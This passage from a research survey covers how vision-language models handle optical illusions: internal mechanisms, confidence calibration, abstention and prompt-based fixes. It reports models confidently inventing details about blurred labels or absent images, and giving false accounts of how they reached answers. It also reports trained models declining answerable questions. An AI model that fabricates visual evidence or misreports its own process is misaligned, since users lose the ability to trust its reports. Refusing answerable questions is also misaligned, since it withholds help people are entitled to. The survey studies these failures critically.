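When an illusion is altered, the picture supports one answer and the model's memory of the original supports another. The closest experiments on models' internals mostly use objects in unusual colours rather than altered lines. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on recoloured images of 575 familiar objects. Each question was about either the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or its usual colour ("What color are most strawberries?").

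| Model | Strange colour, "this" | Strange colour, "most" | Usual colour, "most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.74% | 37.91% | 84.17% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.65% | 47.48% | 87.13% |
| Janus-Pro | 82.61% | 43.30% | 84.52% |

These models mostly reported the strange colour correctly. They made errors when asked for the object's usual colour, answering with the one in the image. Answering "four" about a five-legged dog is the reverse error, since the model gives the usual answer instead of what the image shows. With the logit lens, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the usual colour, "red", often gained probability in the middle-to-late layers before the pictured colour, "blue", overtook it near the end. When the question was about the usual colour, the lead changed at least once in 58% of examples for LLaVA-NeXT but only 11% for Janus-Pro.

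They then built a steering vector from the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the "this" and "most" questions about the same recoloured images. Adding it switched the answer from the usual colour to the one in the image in 92.5% of attempts, and a similar intervention worked 74.6% of the time on a task about which of two objects is bigger. Steering the other way worked in only about 53% of colour cases and 42% of size cases. Since the vector comes from two wordings, it may contain little more than the difference between "this" and "most". The result shows that researchers can make a model answer as if they had asked about the picture, but it doesn't show where the model stores the usual colour.

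The same concern applies to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), which used these images with five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. Lietzow and colleagues patched one attention head at a time between runs where the question was about the colour "here" and runs where it was about the colour "usually". Only 2.5–4.8% of heads stood out. Ablating the heads that carried the answer from one run to the other switched 68–96% of the "usually" answers to the image's colour, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers. They conclude that the models answer from the image by default and need a few specialised heads to answer from knowledge.

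Those heads may have stood out because they respond to the word "usually", so the researchers also looked for heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed. Ablating the heads found this way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture, depending on the model. These answers were still harder to disrupt, but the asymmetry was much smaller in some cases.

The two studies seem to disagree about timing, but their methods measure different things. Using the logit lens, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the answer from stored knowledge appears at earlier layers than the answer from the image. Using patching, Lietzow and colleagues found that patches carrying the image answer take effect at earlier layers than patches carrying the knowledge answer. The logit lens converts a vector from an intermediate layer into the word it most strongly predicts, while patching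 shows how early a swap is enough to change the final answer. The logit lens is known to distort vectors from earlier layers, so the order it suggests is less reliable.

Models can favour the picture even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, paired odd pictures with unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. The commonsense word was more probable than the picture's word in only 27% of the 436 examples.

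Using the logit lens, Ortu and colleagues found that attention mostly favoured the picture's word, while MLP blocks mostly favoured the commonsense one. They picked the 20 attention heads that most favoured each word. When they made the first group weight the image less and the second group weight the text more, the commonsense word won in 74% of cases. The opposite change reduced its share to 16%. In Gemma 3 12B, the commonsense word won in up to 83% of cases. The same changes to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect, which makes these results more convincing.

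Zeroing the 10–30% of image tokens that received the most attention from the picture-favouring heads sharply increased commonsense answers, while zeroing random tokens barely did. Reducing those heads' attention to the image had no effect on a standard test of whether an object is present in a picture. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the heads specifically handle conflicts between the picture and common sense, not vision in general. But detecting an object is easy, so other heads may have been enough for it.

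### When the familiar answer wins

The case closest to recall is a model that answers "yellow" when shown a blue banana. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this error in ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 recoloured images from Golovanevsky and colleagues' dataset. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes could already identify the colour well, and about equally well whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". The vectors for the blue banana also differed from those for an ordinary banana by similar amounts in both cases.

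If the encoder had lost the colour in the failures, the probes should have done worse on them, but they did not. This is good evidence that the language model had the colour available and did not use it, though other parts of the argument are weaker.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the gap between the two words' final logits predicted how often a model followed the image (a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models), while the size of the internal difference between blue and yellow bananas did not (0.198). The first correlation is close to circular, because they counted a model as following the image when the image's word had the higher final logit. That word isn't always the answer a user would read. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the image's colour ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next words, so these models would usually have started their answers with something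 else. InternVL2 followed the image 58% of the time by the logit measure, but its accuracy before steering was 83.6% on 293 of the same images.

They also patched vectors from an ordinary yellow banana into the run on a blue one, at a layer chosen from the point where the image's colour overtakes the usual one. Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60–84% of outputs from the image's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last position changed 0–1%, and the image tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect. At that depth the colour was still in the image tokens, which agrees with the late transfer that Takatsuki and colleagues found. Lietzow and colleagues could patch the last position successfully because they changed the question instead of the image, and worked at later layers as well. Inserting a yellow banana's vectors is much like showing the model a yellow banana, so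 the experiment shows where the colour is but doesn't explain why a model sometimes doesn't use it.

Steering at early layers raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in the three models tested, from baselines of 84–88%. At best it removed about 30% of the errors, so researchers still have no reliable way to make a model use the evidence they know is present.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, make a similar case for questions about documents, receipts and text in photographs. They used images in which people had marked the area containing the answer. The models' deeper layers gave more attention to that area than to the rest of the image, even when the models answered incorrectly. The researchers then darkened the areas that received little attention and asked the questions again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, whereas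 telling the models to attend to the evidence changed it by less than a point.

Some of these errors could still be perceptual, because a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread its digits. The biggest improvement, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, also can't show that this model had already found the evidence. For technical reasons, Liu and colleagues chose what to darken in that case using the attention of another model, Qwen2.5-VL.

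### The missing test on illusions

None of these experiments used an altered illusion with lines or discs. A blue banana is much easier, because every patch of it is blue, whereas the model has to work out a line's length from patches that are far apart. A model could retain the banana's colour perfectly and still lose a 10% difference in length between two Müller-Lyer lines. Vo and colleagues' leg-counting classifier is closer to this problem, but it used encoders from different models than the ones whose errors they reported.

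The range of models is also narrow. Most have between 2 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. Takatsuki and colleagues analyzed the internals of one model and Agate those of another, and both models use a version of the CLIP encoder. The diagnosis that GPT-5 detects the change but still recalls the textbook answer is based only on its answers, because outsiders can't patch or probe the model.

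Qwen3-VL-32B would make a good substitute because it is an open model and its answers to size illusions followed nearly the same pattern as GPT-5's. Researchers could train a probe on its image tokens to distinguish equal from unequal lines without fins, then apply it to the same lines with fins. If the probe still detected the difference while the model answered "same", the error could not come from the encoder. If the probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the fins might have destroyed the information or only changed how the vectors encode it.

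## Confidence, abstention and truthful reports of what an image shows

People who use a model usually can't inspect its image tokens, so they have only its answer and any confidence reported with it. The right level of confidence depends on what the picture contains.

An altered Müller-Lyer figure, with lines of different lengths, shows which line is longer. A model that answers "same" has misread the figure or ignored what it read, and it should have low confidence in that answer. For the duck-rabbit, "duck, 50% confident" is a poor answer because it implies that one animal is correct and the model couldn't tell which. The model should be highly confident that people can see either animal. For a peephole view of the empty Ames room, the model should abstain from saying whether the room is rectangular, and be confident that the image doesn't contain enough information to tell.

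If a model gives "duck" and "rabbit" a probability of 0.5 each, we can't tell from those probabilities alone whether it has detected both readings or has a badly blurred picture of a duck.

### Calibration in ten answers

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, define as

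$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here the researchers have sorted $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers ten questions about illusions (the figures are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
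|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 40 points |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |

$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac{6}{10}\times0.40+\tfrac{4}{10}\times0.15=0.30$$

The model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 60%, a difference of only 18 points. ECE is higher because underconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in the other. Ten answers are far too few for a real test. If the model had got one more of the six confident answers right, its ECE would have been 0.20.

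A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 got 92% of the original illusions right and 4% of the altered ones. On an equal mix of the two, its accuracy would be 48%, so it could give 48% confidence for every answer and have an ECE close to zero.

Researchers therefore also measure whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant confidence of 48% gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance. The ten answers above form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 3 pairs, the same confidence in 12 and lower confidence in 9, so the AUC is (3 + 6)/24 = 0.375. Picking the more confident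 answer from each pair would therefore be less accurate than picking at random.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. Xuan and colleagues did this in 2025 on several sets of questions about images and videos, and most models were overconfident. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3, on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. GPT-4.1 was right 65.0% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.321, and o3 was right 73.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.047. The difference in ECE was larger on the mathematical problems of MathVision, where GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.535 and o3 had 0.111.

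Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's good calibration to its training to use images while reasoning. But o4-mini, which they put in the same category, had an expected calibration error of 0.327 on MathVision, so that kind of training doesn't guarantee good calibration.

They also gave models the same content as a picture and as text, such as a function shown as a graph and as a formula. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 for pictures and 0.131 for text, and most other models were also worse calibrated with pictures. o3 was one of the exceptions, with an ECE of 0.037 for pictures and 0.081 for text.

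*VMMU* (2025), a benchmark in Vietnamese, has similar results:

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.76% | 48.20 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.22% | 33.76 points |
| o3 | 56.72% | 17.66 points |

A model's average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than its ECE, so Gemini must have been right at least 59.46% of the time. Since o3 was the most accurate of the three, its accuracy must have been higher still. Its average confidence was below 59.46%, so o3, the best-calibrated model, was underconfident on average.

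A model can also give a reasonable confidence score without checking its own work. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained for better calibration. The models wrote out their reasoning on problems with diagrams and then gave a confidence score. Their confidence fell modestly when the researchers hid a quarter to three quarters of the reasoning from them, but went back up when all of it was hidden.

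They also compared a model's confidence just before it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck" with its confidence at the end of that sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for the calibrated version, and it did not tend to fall. A successful recheck could keep confidence from falling, but one sentence is often too short to finish a recheck. The analysis covers only small models and mainly mathematics, so its findings may not hold for a model like o3. It does show how a model could state a suitable confidence score by learning roughly how hard a type of question is, without assessing the particular answer.

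### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers who have access to a model's token probabilities can use those as its confidence instead, so a probability of 0.9 for "same" counts as 90% confidence. This works badly when several wordings share one meaning. A model that gives "same" 0.45 and "equal" 0.45 has put 0.9 on a single answer, but the probability of either word alone would make it look unsure. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports that token probabilities and stated confidence often disagree, but that both can also be close to 100% in the same case. On MathVista's hard problems, ECE stayed above 20 points with every prompt the researchers used to ask for confidence.

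A third approach is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers of "same" give $H=0$, while seven of "same" and three of "top" give 0.61, near the maximum of 0.69 for two groups.

Agreement among repeated answers measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, not whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives "same" a probability of 0.98 for two plainly unequal Müller-Lyer lines. Ten sampled answers will all be "same", and therefore wrong, with probability $0.98^{10}\approx0.82$. Asking again samples from the same distribution and brings no new evidence about the lines. Rewording the question may not help either, since VI-Probe found answers that were coherent but wrong.

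In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and used the logit lens to measure how clearly each image token pointed to a single word. The model's repeated answers varied when the tokens were indefinite, but it mostly gave the same wrong answer when they were definite.

Their remedy is to change the picture slightly. They add faint random noise to make ten copies, get one answer for each, and group the answers by meaning. The uncertainty score is

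$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'}),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ is now a typical answer from that group, and $d$ is the difference in meaning between two such answers. If seven copies give "same", three give "top", and $d=1$, then $u=2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$.

No one seems to have published a measurement of calibration on classic illusions. Huy and colleagues come closest. Their test sets include the collection by Vo and colleagues, which contains some illusions, and VILP, whose questions suggest an answer that the picture contradicts. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

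| Source of the score | Vo and colleagues' set, Qwen2.5-VL | Same set, Gemma 3 4B | VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | VILP, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.722 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.503 |
| Token probabilities (average entropy) | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.507 | 0.528 |
| Repeated answers, same picture | 0.728 | 0.700 | 0.535 | 0.660 |
| Answers to noisy copies | 0.826 | 0.776 | 0.650 | 0.665 |

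Noisy copies did best throughout, though on VILP the score was far from reliable, and for Gemma it barely beat plain repetition. These figures don't measure calibration, since a model that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUC.

It is also unclear whether the method measures what Huy and colleagues call "visual ambiguity". An animal with an extra leg isn't ambiguous, because anyone can count the legs. In a check on ordinary photographs, the AUC was 0.711 without noise, 0.791 with noise on the objects in question, and 0.752 with noise everywhere except on those objects, so part of the benefit may come from finding answers that any disturbance would change. Faint noise leaves the Müller-Lyer fins recognisable, so a model that recalls the textbook answer would probably give it for all ten copies.

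### Confident about a face in a socket

*Pareidolia* is seeing a face in something that has none, such as an electrical socket. *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used about 5,000 photographs in which people had marked such faces and noted whether they looked human, animal, cartoon-like, alien or something else. Six models chose among the same five categories, and the researchers measured each model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities across them.

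LLaVA-1.5-7B, the only model of the six that answers in text, was almost certain of its choices and also the most likely to label a non-human face as human. Two object detectors also had low entropy but seldom reported a human. A classifier trained without text was very uncertain and showed little bias towards "human". Low uncertainty therefore occurred with both the most biased and the most cautious behaviour.

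Chen and colleagues later revised the study as *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, adding controls and more text-generating models. One control replaced the face with a blank patch of its average colour. Qwen2-VL labelled none of the blank patches human when the prompt listed only the category names, but all of them when the prompt defined the categories as kinds of face ("human: a human face"). With those definitions, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 59% of the real regions human and none of the blank patches. When the prompt also said that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 labelled nearly everything human, including the blank patches.

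The prompt required models to choose the single best category if uncertain, which gave them little opportunity to express doubt. This can't fully explain their answers, because Qwen2-VL also described a person in the blank patches when asked an open question, and it produced the same description, word for word, without an image. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, but the blank patch is a simple control that would work equally well for current models.

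### Labels that no one could read

More recent models also answer questions about things they can't see. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) present SciFigBench, a test built on 250 charts from scientific papers. They blurred single labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, then asked eight models about them. In one chart they blurred "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the figure.

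| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions of intact charts (0–100) | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Admitted the problem when asked about the blurred label | 8% | 71% |
| Mentioned the problem in a general description | 23% | 59% |
| Resisted questions about chart elements that don't exist (0–1) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Resisted questions that the chart can't answer (0–1) | 0.92 | 0.95 |

GPT-5.2 made up an answer 96% of the time, so in a few cases it must have admitted the problem and answered anyway. Gemini was almost equally good at describing charts, so chart-reading skill doesn't explain the difference.

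GPT-5.2 was evidently able to decline to answer, since it nearly always did so when a question asked for something the chart didn't contain, such as the statistical significance of a difference. It reported the blur more often when describing the chart than when answering a direct question. Oamen and colleagues suggest this is because training for helpfulness encourages definite answers. A question about the blurred label may also be harder to recognise as unanswerable, because its wording is ordinary and the problem is visible only in the image.

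Other blurred labels were recoverable, such as a missing number in a regular sequence. When the models answered these, Gemini was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. For the unrecoverable labels, the share of right answers ranged from 5% to 14% across all the models. The scores for recoverable labels count only the answers given, so they don't show whether Gemini also declined to answer when it could have worked out the label.

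### When to answer, list or ask

Abstaining is only one way to deal with uncertainty. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, sort questions about photographs into four levels:

- **Level 0.** The question is clear, so the model should answer it.
- **Level 1.** The question contains a vague word such as "this", but the picture makes the meaning obvious. The model should work it out and answer.
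- **Level 2.** Two or three things could be meant. The model should cover them all, for instance by describing what each of two baseball players is doing.
- **Level 3.** Many things could be meant, such as "this furniture" in a crowded room. The model should ask which one.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.67% | 0.67% | 0.33% | 0.78% |
| GPT-5, with the four strategies in the prompt | 94.56% | 59.0% | 10.67% | 4.78% |
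| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.00% | 5.22% | 4.44% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the four strategies | 99.11% | 8.0% | 10.68% | 30.11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on the task | 99.56% | 77.0% | 82.22% | 86.33% |

These percentages measure how often a model used the intended strategy, whether or not its factual claims were right. GPT-5's claims matched the image 98.4% of the time, so it mainly erred by picking one possible meaning and answering as if there were no other.

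The Level 1 scores make the models look worse than they are. The example answer for that level explains what "this" refers to before answering, and a plain answer apparently counts as Level 0. But a person who asks "What toppings are on this?" about a hot dog would be content with "mustard and ketchup". Jang and Kim merged the two levels into "answer directly" when they asked people which strategy they would choose.

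Those people agreed with the benchmark on 98 of 100 questions from Levels 0 and 1, but on only 64 of 100 from Levels 2 and 3. The small trained model matched the labels more often than people did on the harder levels, so it had partly learned this benchmark's rule for when to list and when to ask. But GPT-5 and Gemini scored near zero on those levels, which is too low to be explained by disagreement about that rule.

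AQuA's strategies for vague questions also apply fairly well to ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, where a model should list both readings. Asked "Which square is darker?" about the checker shadow, it should give three answers, covering the pixel values, how dark the squares look and the paint on the depicted squares. Asking for clarification makes less sense there, because one sentence can cover all the answers.

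### Describing pictures that were never supplied

A model can also confidently describe an image it was never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without supplying an image. It counted a response as a *mirage* if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly add in benchmarks, most models did it 90–100% of the time.

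The invented details included licence plate numbers and diagnoses. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without providing any images. It named a disease much more often than it answered "normal" or refused.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a larger set that included blank and unrelated images, and reported mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%. They reduced the rate to 7.5% by using a separate encoder to check whether the image matched the question and withholding the answer if it didn't. This would catch a missing X-ray but not an altered Müller-Lyer figure, because the altered figure still matches the question.

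Mirages can also produce correct answers. On six standard benchmarks, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. That figure includes lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice questions, especially yes/no ones, where a random guess is right half the time. But luck doesn't explain their most extreme result. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed, outscored radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark, so it must have learned to exploit patterns in the wording.

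The model without the images also wrote explanations much like those of models that had them. An explanation that mentions visual details is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture, whether the picture is an X-ray or a pair of lines. GPT-5 did something similar with an illusion in VI-Probe when it gave the textbook answer about circles that had been removed.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to detect the same problem when a picture is present, by comparing a model's answers with and without it. If the answers match, the picture may have made no difference. This comparison reveals little for an original Müller-Lyer figure, because a model could answer "the lines are equal" either by measuring them or by remembering the illusion. The comparison is more informative for an altered figure, where a model that used the picture should change its answer.

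### "The top line looks longer to me"

When a person says a line looks longer to them, they are reporting their own experience, and other people generally accept the report. The same sentence from a model could be a claim about how people see the figure, about the model's own processing, or about an experience of its own. The first claim can be true whatever happens inside the model. The experiments in this field cannot test the third.

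The claim about processing is testable in principle. It is true only if the fins shift the model's internal estimate of the line's length and that shift causes the report. Researchers could look for the shift with a probe, then use steering to remove it while leaving the fins in the picture. If the model still wrote that the top line looks longer to it, the sentence would have another source, most likely what people have written about the illusion.

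Nobody seems to have run this test on an illusion, but there are reasons to doubt such reports. In Agate's experiments, the image encoder often contained evidence for both readings of a figure when the caption named only one, so captions don't just reproduce what the encoder detected. Yang, Han and colleagues found that stated confidence, also a kind of self-report, hardly depended on the reasoning it was supposed to assess. Qwen2-VL gave the same description of a person for a blank patch as for no image, although the description was worded like any other.

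A given report could still be true. A model may well have an internal estimate that the fins distort, and Watanabe's models followed the fins even after a prompt had stated a false fact against them. But the model would need some access to that estimate to report it, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same sentence without any. Until someone shows that a model has this access, "most people see the top line as longer" is the better wording, because it gives the user the same useful information and human viewers can confirm it.

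### What a truthful answer contains

A truthful answer to a question about an illusion states the physical fact and how the model established it. It also mentions how the figure looks to people, if that differs from the fact, and what cannot be determined from the picture.

A model can state a true fact but give a false account of how it established it. "I measured both lines and they are equal" is untrue if the model only recognised the figure, even when the lines are equal. This is the more harmful kind of error because a user who believes the model measured the lines has no reason to check.

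| Picture and question | A truthful short answer |
|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer figure, after measuring: "Which line is longer?" | "Neither. Both are 400 pixels long, though most people see the top one as longer." |
| The same figure, without measuring | "This looks like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines are equal. I haven't measured these." |
| Checker shadow: "Which square is darker?" | "The two patches are the same grey in the image. The one outside the shadow looks darker, and on a real board it would be." |
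| Empty Ames room through the peephole: "Is this room rectangular?" | "It looks rectangular, but a distorted room could look identical from this spot." |
| Chart with a blurred label: "What does this label say?" | "I can't read it, and nothing else in the chart identifies it." |

The second answer is the most useful for altered illusions. A model that can't reliably compare the lines would still be wrong to assert that they are equal, but the user can see which part to doubt because the answer separates what the model recalled from what it checked.

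Answers like these could turn into hedging. If a model warns that every picture might be an illusion, the warning carries no information. The leading models in Ullman's tests already called some plain control images illusions, and many answers in IllusionReasoning avoided error by leaving out the part of the photograph that mattered.

Training a model to decline can also make it decline too often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) describes training that eliminated made-up answers about blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved a real image of the right kind but not the one in question, such as another scan. However, the trained model sometimes declined to answer about a good image.

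Wrong refusals add up because most images are readable. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and that a model declines 71% of those, the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it couldn't read the blurred labels. Suppose it also declines 10% of the answerable questions (an invented figure). It then declines about 36 questions correctly and 95 wrongly, so nearly three quarters of its refusals are mistakes. A benchmark of only unanswerable questions would not count these mistakes and would reward a model that never answers.

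How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth 0, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right is worth $p-c(1-p)$. It pays to answer when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold for answering is 50%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. The rule only works if $p$ is well calibrated, so overconfidence matters even for a model that is willing to abstain. A model that puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is really 50% will answer in both cases.

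The objection applies to blanket caution but not to the answers in the table. "A duck or a rabbit" commits the model to two specific readings that a user can check. "I haven't measured these" briefly states a fact about what the model did. If the user asks which of two plainly different lines is longer and the model has good evidence, "the bottom one" is a complete and truthful answer.

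## Prompts, image processing and tools that change the answer

A model that says it hasn't measured two lines may be truthful, but that doesn't help a user who wants to know which is longer. Researchers have tried to get better answers from existing models by rewording the instructions, drawing guide marks on the picture, removing the inducers (the surrounding elements that cause the illusion), and giving models tools such as cropping. An intervention that makes a model answer "different" more often will raise its score on altered illusions even if the model perceives the images no better, so researchers also need to test it on the originals, where the correct answer is "same".

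### Telling the model to look

Sun and colleagues gave the VI-Probe models a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question. It told them to set aside world knowledge, language priors and typical patterns, weigh "equal" against "not equal", and judge only from what they could perceive in the image. These are some of the results for size and length illusions, in percent:

| Model | Originals, without → with prompt | Altered, without → with prompt | Average of the two |
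|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35 → 14.05 | 1.98 → 65.95 | 50.2 → 40.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.26 → 60.33 | 6.78 → 41.40 | 48.0 → 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69 → 58.68 | 22.98 → 51.24 | 50.3 → 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33 → 38.84 | 41.07 → 63.97 | 50.7 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21 → 65.29 | 2.23 → 22.89 | 48.2 → 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57 → 38.02 | 17.36 → 30.66 | 14.5 → 34.3 |

GPT-5 gained 63.97 points on altered illusions and lost 84.30 on originals. Better eyesight would have raised the first score without lowering the second.

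A model whose answers don't depend on the image can gain on altered figures only by losing as much on originals. If a prompt made it answer "different" 66% of the time instead of 2%, it would gain 64 points on altered figures and lose 64 on originals. GPT-5 did worse than that, because its accuracy on originals fell to 14% rather than 34%. With the prompt, twelve of the 15 models scored higher on altered images and lower on originals. The three that gained on both were small Qwen2.5 models. The smallest had often contradicted itself when the question was reversed, so the prompt may only have made its answers more consistent.

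Sun and colleagues describe the change as a switch between recall and visual analysis. They take GPT-5's 65.95% as evidence that it can see the differences when it doesn't rely on recall. The controls give this some support, since GPT-5 scored almost the same (65.37%) with the prompt on altered images without inducers. But it also got every equal pair right in those controls, compared with 14% when the inducers were present, so it wasn't comparing the targets in the full figures as well as it could compare plain ones.

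The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. An instruction to disregard typical patterns implies that the typical answer is wrong, so a model that recognises the Ebbinghaus figure could answer "different". The prompt also asks for a judgement based "exclusively on direct visual perception", and a person who took that literally would say that two equal Ebbinghaus discs look different. Watanabe's warning not to be fooled by appearances had the opposite effect on Claude's answers, and it also seems to have changed how the model interpreted the question. A percept-like computation in GPT-5 could produce the same fall on originals. Asking which disc is larger would help distinguish these explanations, because an answer driven by the surrounding circles should name the disc those circles make look larger, while a mere preference for "different" gives no reason to choose either one.

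Some of the effect was a general push towards answering "different". When there were no inducers, and so no illusion to recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 33 points on equal targets and gained 21 on unequal ones. The prompt did help a few models with plain shapes. GPT-5 Mini's score on unequal controls rose from 32.64% to 58.10%, while its score on equal ones fell by only 3 points.

### Marks drawn on the image

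Sun and colleagues also drew alignment marks or measurement grids over the figures, which should make comparison easier. These additions raised accuracy on the original images for 13 of the 15 models, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 6.1 points. On altered images, accuracy fell for 13 models, and the average change was a loss of 5.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4 points on originals and lost 18 on altered images.

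So the marks mostly pushed answers towards "equal", the opposite of the prompt's effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that the marks act as cues that complete a familiar pattern. This is plausible, since textbooks often include guide lines over an illusion to prove that its lines are equal, and a model might associate them with that conclusion. However, VI-Probe has no controls with marks, so it can't show whether the marks would help a model compare two bare lines.

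### A competition with no training allowed

The DataCV Workshop (2026) at the CVPR conference ran a challenge to test how far such methods could go. Teams could change the prompt, the image or the procedure but not the model's weights. Task I used yes/no questions about VI-Probe images. The score was the average of accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the altered images. Each image came with one question instead of VI-Probe's opposite pair, so guessing would score 50%, the same as always giving the textbook answer. Task II used multiple-choice questions about real-world illusions and anomalies, from the benchmark by Hou and colleagues.

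| Task I entry | Method | Originals | Altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | Drawing and cropping tools | 81.43% | 61.90% | 71.67% |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompt only | 70.48% | 67.62% | 69.05% |
| Zha and colleagues | Image processing, prompts and voting | 98.57% | 82.38% | 90.48% |

Two papers in the table claim second place in Task I. Guo and colleagues place themselves second in the ranking they published, which matches the workshop's awards. Zha and colleagues also say they came second, 0.47 points behind the winner, but no score near 90% appears in that ranking. The two papers may describe different versions of the ranking, but neither explains the difference, so Zha and colleagues' 90.48% isn't safely comparable with the other two rows. Wang and Wang won the task, but their paper gives no accuracy figures, so the scores in their row are those of the first-placed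 team in Guo and colleagues' ranking, which lists teams by username.

In their prompt, Guo and colleagues tell the model not to estimate lengths, angles or counts, on the grounds that such estimates are unreliable. They tell it instead to separate the targets from the background, compare them visually, and then argue against its own first answer. Their two scores are nearly equal and both well above 50%, which the model couldn't achieve by always giving the same answer. They don't name the model or report its score without the prompt, so it is unknown how much the prompt contributed to these results.

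### Removing the inducers

Zha and colleagues altered the pictures before giving them to Claude Opus 4.6. Their software uses keywords in the question to identify which of seven types of illusion it concerns, then applies the image processing for that type.

- **Size.** For the Ebbinghaus figure, it keeps only the orange pixels, which removes the surrounding circles. It then mirrors the left half of the picture and lays it half-transparent over the right half. Equal discs coincide, while unequal ones leave a visible ring.
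- **Colour.** It cuts out the two targets and puts them side by side on neutral grey.
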